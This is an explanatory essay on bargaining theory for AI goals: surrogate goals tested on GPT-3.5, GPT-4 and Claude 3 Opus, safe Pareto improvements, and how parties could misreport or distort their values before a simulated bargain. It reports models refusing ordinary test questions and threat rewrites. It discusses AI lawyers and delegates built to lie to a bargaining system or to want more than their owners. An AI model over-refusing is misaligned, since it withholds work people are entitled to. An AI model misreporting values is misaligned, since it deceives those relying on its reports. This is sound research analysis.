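| Typical change in scenarios without threats | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
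| Effect on ability tests | Large losses for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The methods in the first row ranked in the same order for all the models. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. When the model detects no money-burning threat, it answers the original question. The procedure worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

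With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the ability tests, mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4 did not do much worse on these tests, but it refused far more often when asked about the statements on goals and character. On the 197 statements that every model answered under every method, the interventions had little or no effect on whether the models agreed.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In the most direct method, they paired each money-burning threat with the model's own response to the matching ordinary threat. The model learned to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about harms such as damage to David's reputation. This method worked surprisingly well, and better than training on responses from the more capable GPT-4.

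These results show that developers can give a language model a surrogate goal in simple cases. The researchers fine-tuned the models in April 2024, so newer models might follow the simple prompt better. A larger limitation is that the experiments included no threatener, so they measured how the target responds to each threat but not whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues also note that real cases may have no obvious match between threats. For instance, if David could answer the rumours with advertisements, it is unclear what the corresponding response to burning money would be.

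The Center on Long-Term Risk's current research agenda focuses on a different risk, that early AIs or their developers will make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center wants to find out when current models recommend such commitments, overlook safe Pareto improvements or reason badly about them. It would test the models first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents. It also plans to write advice for AI companies and to build a benchmark of which parts of this research AI can do, since it has found current models mostly poor at the conceptual work.

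### Why a threatener might ignore the substitute

Bob may know things about his costs that Alice doesn't, such as that he can buy a weapon cheaply but has no access to platinum. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but doing so weakens Alice's bargaining position.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, gives a model of this trade-off. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out the original threat and θ_S its payoff from carrying out the surrogate one. Only the threatener knows these numbers, and it chooses the surrogate threat when θ_S is larger. If a carried-out threat would cost the target T and happens with probability *p*, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

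*p* × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

But when θ_S is larger, the threatener has less to lose from a failure. If the target fully believes the threat, the Nash solution gives the threatener an extra (θ_S − θ_O)/2.

In Baumann's example, both payoffs vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat's average is higher by μ. The values below come from his formulas.

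| μ | Chance that the threat moves to the surrogate goal | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If T is 60 and threateners carry out 5% of threats, the target saves about 2.76 units and loses 1.03 by setting μ = 2. If T is only 10, the loss exceeds the saving in every row. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats of extreme harm, which also worry Baumann most.

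A threatener may also prefer the original threat because it puts pressure on more people. If Alice's relatives want her to live, a death threat gives Bob leverage over the whole family, but the sphere matters only to Alice. Baumann suggests that people adopt similar surrogate goals if their real goals are similar, and different ones otherwise. This would be hard to coordinate, and some people might gain by choosing a surrogate goal that doesn't match their real one.

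Another difficulty is credibility, because Bob will threaten to create the sphere only if he believes Alice cares about it. People usually infer what others value from their actions, and Alice spends money on staying alive but never on preventing spheres. Spending money on that would make her more convincing, but it would waste resources. Once she has changed her goals, she has a reason to hide the new one, so it's easier to announce the change beforehand. Baumann thinks advanced AI systems could avoid the problem if others could inspect their goals or simulate the systems accurately.

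Yudkowsky objected that the new goal might not last. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that she could commit to keeping her new values, although he admitted it isn't clear how.

### Why the parties might demand more

A surrogate goal makes conflict less harmful, which could encourage the parties to take more risks. The following calculation is the author's own and uses the earlier territory game. It assumes each state demands or concedes at random, with probabilities that leave the other state indifferent between demanding and conceding.

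| | Chance that each state demands | Chance that both demand | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armies | 30% | 9% | 41 |
| No armies, same behaviour as before | 30% | 9% | 45.5 |
| No armies, states respond to the lower cost | 60% | 36% | 32 |

The arrangement helps both states if their delegates bargain as before. But if the delegates respond to the reduced harm from a clash, clashes become four times as common. Each clash now harms a state only through the lost deal, but so many deals fail that both states end up worse off than with armies.

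Even if delegates are told to ignore the reduced harm from conflict, the people who send them might choose more aggressive delegates because they know that a conflict would be harmless. Oesterheld has given the example of someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years and makes many other decisions differently in the meantime. The Center on Long-Term Risk links this concern to researcher Vojtěch Kovařík's objection that the usual framing of these arrangements is unrealistic.

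The Center distinguishes two conditions that might prevent the problem. Under participation independence, a party demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same amount as it would have if it had known that the other side wouldn't take part. A party that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had expected a refusal, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary. If it is, a party should probably adopt its surrogate goal before it decides what to demand. It would then already care about the threats it might face, so it wouldn't want to inflate its demands.

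### When each side has reason to take part

Even if everyone would gain from a safe Pareto improvement, each party has reason to agree to it only if that party expects to gain by agreeing. Center on Long-Term Risk lists three reasons why a party might hold back. Others who take part might bargain harder against that party, and so might those who refuse to take part. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem.

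DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which none of these problems arises. In their arrangement, the parties try to renegotiate after a failure, and no party does worse than it would by conceding everything the others demanded. If a party accepts only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than that side's own complete surrender, the other side gains nothing by provoking a failure. In the earlier war, A would accept a fallback that raised B's payoff from −10 to 0, but not one that raised it to 40, so B would prefer the agreement worth 20.

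Their result depends on strong assumptions. The parties commit to their strategies independently, so nobody can influence another by committing first. Each can verify how the other's strategy would have responded to different commitments. Nobody expects a party that refuses the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such a party would lose its right to the fallback, which would defeat the purpose of bargaining harder.

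In its agenda, the Center questions parts of this. A party might react only to whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, not to the details of the opponent's strategy. One of the published algorithms also offers the fallback unconditionally, which makes it open to exploitation and needs correcting. In unpublished work, the Center has found that the main argument doesn't seem to require independent commitments, but it hasn't checked this precisely.

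Oesterheld has also pointed out that even if a surrogate goal improves on what B would otherwise have done, it may not beat every alternative, such as refusing all threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by starting from any strategy the parties might have chosen.

### Surrogate goals in a simulated bargain

The Center's example of two AIs negotiating over a successor's values is close to a simulated bargain, but its agents are real and can attack each other. The application to simulated parties below is the author's own inference.

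A designer could give every delegate a surrogate goal before the bargaining starts. Some of the problems above would then be easier to solve, because the designer could show each delegate the others' utility functions, prevent delegates from changing them, and match similar goals with similar surrogate goals. The delegates could still demand more if the designer let them take into account that failure would harm their parties less. But a delegate with a surrogate goal doesn't have to believe that failure would hurt the party it represents. This avoids a weakness of Bostrom and Ord's parliament, whose delegates must not know that the option with the most votes will win.

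The benefit depends on how evenly matched the parties are. In the earlier example of two evenly matched parties who threaten each other, each averages 43.5 units, compared with 47.5 without threats. If both have surrogate goals, each loses only the 20 units it burns in a failure, and the average rises to 46.5, which recovers 3 of the 4 units each had lost. When only A could threaten, surrogate goals recovered only 3 of the 22 units B had lost, because they did not change the coerced division.

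If the designer computes the Nash solution directly, the bargain never fails, so a surrogate goal doesn't protect anyone. The threats would still set the disagreement point, so A would still get 70 units.

Surrogate goals also offer little protection against parties who want the harm itself. Bob threatens Alice's life only because she values it, so threatening to create a sphere she dreads equally would serve him just as well. Cederborg's fanatics, however, want heretics to suffer, so burning money would not satisfy them. Under the random-dictator baseline, they would still vote for punishment, and the heretics' delegates would still make concessions to avoid it.

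The designer must also keep the surrogate goals out of the final agreement. Otherwise, a delegate might give up part of its party's share for a promise that nobody will ever burn money, and the AI would spend resources keeping that promise. One solution is to count the surrogate goals only when the delegates work out what failing to agree would be worth, and to judge the agreement by what the parties really want.

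For an AI's goal, a fixed disagreement point seems more useful, since it removes the gains from threats as well as the damage. A simulated conflict suits the river treaty better, because the states may want "fair share" to reflect what each could do to the other. If the simulated delegations failed to agree, the AI could simulate the dispute that would have followed and award each state the water it would have ended up with, without any real dams being broken or crops ruined. The delegations would have to bargain as if that damage were real, and the treaty would need to prevent either state from doing better by making the talks fail. The simulation would also have to be simple enough to contain nobody who could suffer.

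## How parties could distort their values before the simulation

The calculations so far have used the parties' true utilities. But people who expect a simulated bargain to count their values have a reason to distort those values beforehand. They could misreport what they want, or build a delegate that wants more than they do. They could also change their values themselves, to become harder to satisfy or more willing to harm others. Rules about what delegates may do can't prevent any of this, because it happens before the simulation starts.

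### Lying about risk

Under the Nash solution, a party can gain just by lying about its attitude to risk. In the first example of the Nash solution, one party (A) valued its share of 100 units at the square root of the number of units, while the other (B) valued every unit equally. A got only a third of the units. A is risk-averse, since it values a certain 25 units as much as a 50% chance of getting all 100. If A claims to value every unit equally, it gets half.

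B can lie too. The table lists A's share first.

| | B claims equal value per unit | B claims square roots |
|---|---|---|
| A claims equal value per unit | 50, 50 | 67, 33 |
| A claims square roots | 33, 67 | 50, 50 |

Each party gets more by claiming to value every unit equally, whatever the other party claims. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) finds the same pattern in an imaginary tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

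Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. When two parties bargain, each does better against an opponent who is more risk-averse but otherwise has the same preferences. The result also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which penalises caution less. An honest A would get 38 units under that rule, so lying would gain it 12 units instead of 17.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, assumed that everyone knows how each party ranks the riskless outcomes and that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. They showed that each party's best report is then the least risk-averse one that fits its ranking, whatever the other party reports. When the parties are dividing a single good, both claim to be indifferent to risk and they split it equally.

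That result is fairly harmless, and A might call it fairer than the honest one. But it depends on forbidding the parties to claim that they enjoy risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes this ban and adds a coin toss that decides who gets everything if the parties are too greedy for their reports to be compatible. In his example, the parties have the same attitudes to risk as A and B, and any split that gives A between 25 and 50 units can be an equilibrium. A won't accept less than 25 units and B won't accept less than 50, because the coin toss is worth that much to them.

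A party that can commit to its report first can choose among these splits. B could commit to a report under which the Nash solution gives it at least 74 units, and A would do better to accept 26 than to force the coin toss. If people knew the rules of a simulated bargain years in advance, they might race to commit first.

### Lying about what one wants

With several goods, parties can also lie about which ones they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that such lies need not do much harm. A market could divide the goods by giving both parties the same budget and letting them buy what they really want, at prices that leave no shortage or surplus. Sobel showed that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, any division this market could produce is also an equilibrium when both parties lie.

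Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that lying can also lead to worse equilibria, which waste possible gains. He extends Sobel's result to many parties and to public goods, which everyone shares, but only by assuming that people would always rather have some of every good than go without one. With public goods, if even one of two parties doesn't fit this assumption, their lies can produce a wasteful outcome.

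An AI's goal is more like a public good than a stock of goods to divide, since everyone has to live with the result. These models also assume that each party only wants more for itself, so they don't cover a party that pretends to find other people's way of life unbearable.

### Delegates that want too much

In the 2010 discussion of Dai's scheme, one participant described how to cheat when each person supplies an AI. Someone whose ideal amount of X is 6 could program their AI to want 12. That AI would then "back off" to 6 in exchange for concessions on Y from AIs that don't care much about X.

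Another participant replied that if the AIs can't read each other's minds, there is no need to deceive one's own, because an AI that knows the truth could lie to the others more skilfully. Building false values into a delegate therefore makes most sense when the others can inspect it. A designer who lets delegates read each other's utility functions, to prevent failures caused by private information, strengthens the incentive to build in false values. Doing so is also risky for the owner, because a delegate that really wants 12 may try to get it by trading away something its owner needs.

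Participants in the discussion recognised misreporting as a standard concern in bargaining theory, and one argued that designers would have to solve it anyway before AIs could negotiate with each other.

### Kosoy's AI lawyers

Kosoy raised the same problem with her proposal for a bargain among everyone alive, in which everyone dies if the talks fail. Even if an AI could learn one person's values perfectly, people would have reasons to lie once it had to combine the values of many. She suggested giving each person an AI lawyer, a virtual agent that tells the bargaining system whatever serves that person best. Nobody would have a reason to lie to their own lawyer, and people who were good at manipulating the system would have no advantage. She accepted that the result would still fall short of the ideal bargain, because the lawyers could lie to the system.

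Dai replied that the lawyers would claim that outcomes acceptable to their clients were worse than death. The Nash solution allows only agreements that every party prefers to failure, so this claim rules out outcomes the client likes less and leaves those the client likes more. If enough lawyers do this, no agreement remains and everyone dies. Each lawyer would keep exaggerating until the added risk of failure outweighed the gain. Dai concluded that the chance of everyone dying could not be zero.

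In an invented example, A and B each have a favourite future, worth 100 to that party and 20 to the other, and death is worth 0 to both. They can agree on any lottery between the two futures.

| A's claimed value for B's future | B's claimed value for A's future | Chance of A's future | A's true payoff | B's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 20 (true) | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| −90 | 20 (true) | 86% | 89 | 31 |
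| −90 | −90 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| −300 | −90 | No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If only A lies, it gains 29 units and B loses 29. If both lie by the same moderate amount, the outcome is the same as if neither had lied. In the last row, A claims to need at least a 75% chance of its own future and B claims to need at least 47%, so everyone dies, although both would have accepted an even lottery.

If B were honest, claiming −300 would guarantee A its favourite future. A would therefore claim −300 rather than −90 if it were more than about 84% sure that B was honest.

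Dai's conclusion depends on the lawyers being unsure of each other's claims. If A's lawyer knew exactly what B's would say, it could exaggerate only as far as possible without causing a breakdown, and both could lie without anyone dying. But with billions of clients, some uncertainty seems likely.

Dai pointed out that if failure actually led to something better than death, and the lawyers knew it, they would lie more because they would have less to lose. He compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ignore the costs they impose on everyone else.

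Kosoy's later two-stage procedure removes part of the incentive to distort values. Its first bargain ignores what people think of each other's lives, so A would gain nothing there by claiming to be horrified by B's life. But A's lawyer could still claim that any modest life for A would be worse than death.

### When it pays to seem cautious

In the lottery example, A gains by seeming more afraid of a bad result than it is, which is the opposite of the lie that Crawford and Varian predict. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain why in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. If an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement would, a more risk-averse party needs better terms to make up for the risk.

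In a bargaining model with incomplete information, the economist Martin J. Osborne found that a party may want to look more risk-averse than it is, even when none of the possible agreements involves risk. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile", because it may not hold if one party is more risk-averse than another over almost all outcomes but not all. So a designer can't correct the parties' reports by assuming that everyone exaggerates in the same direction.

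### Finding out the truth

Kosoy agreed that lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives.

- A less powerful AI could help upload people's minds, meaning copy them into a computer. The final AI would then learn their values by inspecting the copies.
- A less powerful AI could help create perfect lie detectors. Kosoy wondered whether these could catch people who deceive themselves.
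- The final AI could learn from past data, which people produced before it gave them a reason to lie. There may not be enough information in such data.
- The designer could give the AI prior beliefs about human values that rule out at least the most blatant lies.
- Someone might invent bargaining rules under which honesty pays. Most known rules of this kind use money, which doesn't seem applicable here, and many theorems limit what is possible without it.

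The AI's prior beliefs about what people value would help it to reject implausible claims, such as a lawyer's claim that its client would rather die than share a planet with people who have different taste in music. But they could also lead the AI to disbelieve people whose values are sincere but very unusual. Uploading fits a simulated bargain best, since the simulation needs an accurate model of each person anyway. However, an accurate model doesn't protect against people who really changed their values before the simulation.

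### Changing one's own values

The 2010 discussion also includes the objection that people can rewrite their own preferences for strategic reasons if the AI reads values directly from their brains. They may not care that their future selves may be unhappy with the result, since their present selves get what they want.

How a party would best change its values depends on the rule for combining everyone's values. The post *CEV-inspired models* starts with a simple formal version of CEV that adds up people's utilities, after rescaling them so that each person's best possible outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Suppose Alice and Bob like cookies equally, but only Bob minds whippings, and a whipping would be nine times as bad for him as getting all the cookies would be good. His utilities then span ten times the range of Alice's, so after rescaling, each cookie counts a tenth as much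 for him as for her. He would gain influence if he stopped minding whippings, even if nobody would ever whip him.

One reader made the more general point that people would gain by becoming indifferent to differences between extreme outcomes, so that their scale was steepest around the results they expected. Another reader suggested setting the scale using only outcomes on the Pareto frontier. That would usually exclude the whippings, but not if someone else enjoyed them.

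The random-dictator baseline creates a worse incentive. In the earlier calculation, wanting an outcome worth −1,000 to everyone else raised a 1% bloc's population-weighted share from 1% to 11%. Members of an ordinary bloc could make the same gain by coming to want such an outcome. The agreement would include no actual harm, so they would gain even by their old values. If many groups did this, much of the gain might cancel out, but there would be many more people who wanted others hurt.

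### Discounting values that people adopt for strategic reasons

Readers of *CEV-inspired models* discussed whether the AI could look at how people came to have their values and try to cancel the effect of any decision they made in order to influence it. If someone learned to hate a neighbour's religion in order to win concessions, the AI would disregard that hatred, but it would still count the hatred of someone who had always felt it. This would remove the incentive to become dangerous, but it would not help against people who are already dangerous.

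Another proposal is to use what people would have wanted if they had expected a rule that doesn't reward lying, such as letting one person chosen at random decide. A participant objected that people would still lie, by naming something extreme to balance what others wanted. That would work if the AI averaged the answers, but in a lottery the lie only gives a liar who wins a worse outcome than honesty would have.

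The lottery wastes possible compromises, and the participant who suggested it claimed that no rule can both avoid such waste and make honesty safe. The proposal therefore has the AI work out what everyone would have wanted if they had believed the lottery would decide the outcome, and then combine those wishes with an efficient rule.

The imagined people must believe that the lottery is final. If they expected to bargain first, with the lottery held only if bargaining failed, they would again have a reason to become frightening. But believing that one person would soon rule everything might make them more fearful or more devoted to their own group, and the AI would then build these effects into its goal.

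### How far back to look

One participant asked whether his children should benefit if he genetically altered their values in the womb. The children would hold those values sincerely and would have made no strategic choice. The AI would reward the parent if it counted the values, but ignoring them would override what the children care about because of something done to them before they were born.

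One participant replied that the AI should look back as far as it needs to find anyone who shaped a person's values expecting to benefit from them, but admitted that this leaves unclear who has to expect the benefit and who has to receive it. Motives are also often mixed. Parents might raise a child in their faith because they believe in it, while knowing that the AI will count one more believer.

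A fixed cut-off date would be simpler, and Kosoy's suggestion about past data would work similarly. But Yudkowsky published CEV in 2004, so a date before anyone could have prepared for it would exclude everything people have learned since and everyone too young to have had values then.

In the river treaty case, the AI is to simulate the delegations that signed the treaty, so later governments can't change what those delegates wanted. But the delegates could prepare for the simulation by leaving diaries and memos that made them look more stubborn than they were. The AI would have to build its models partly from such records.

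Another suggestion was to let CEV work out how to treat people who change their preferences to game the system. A rough first version would answer this for the next version, and the process would repeat. The participant who proposed this warned that the answers might never settle, or might depend on the starting point. Interest groups would also have a reason to distort their views about the procedure.

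### Wealth and power

If the simulated bargain copies real bargaining power, people can also prepare for it by becoming richer or stronger. One reader of *CEV-inspired models* complained that simulated bargaining would be biased towards the rich and powerful.

Another replied that people may be rich because they put off spending and let others invest what they had earned, so perhaps they deserve some return. He wasn't sure, but he doubted that wealth belonged with race or eye colour among the things that clearly shouldn't influence CEV.

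The first reader answered that people can also become rich by inheritance, by winning a lottery or by robbery, and that wealth gives them the same bargaining power however they got it. The defender of wealth said that anyone who couldn't put off spending would soon lose the money. But a poor person may have to go without most of the time, while a very rich one rarely has to, so a rule that rewarded self-denial would tend to favour the poor. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument from merit. A more practical reason to count wealth was that rich and powerful people might be funding the research, so it would be hard to proceed without their consent.

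The complaint applies less to schemes such as Dai's, where each person has an equal chance in the lottery whatever they own. Kosoy's lawyers would also prevent rich people from gaining by hiring better negotiators, as long as everyone's lawyer was equally good.

But the Nash solution can favour the rich even when nobody makes threats and everyone negotiates equally well. Suppose one person owns 10 units, another owns 1,000, and they are dividing 100 more. Both keep what they own if the talks fail, and each gains the same utility from doubling their wealth, however much they start with. The poorer person gets only about 35 of the 100 units, because the first few matter so much to him that he is unwilling to risk losing them. A designer could offset this by giving poorer people more weight, but that would give people a reason to look poor.
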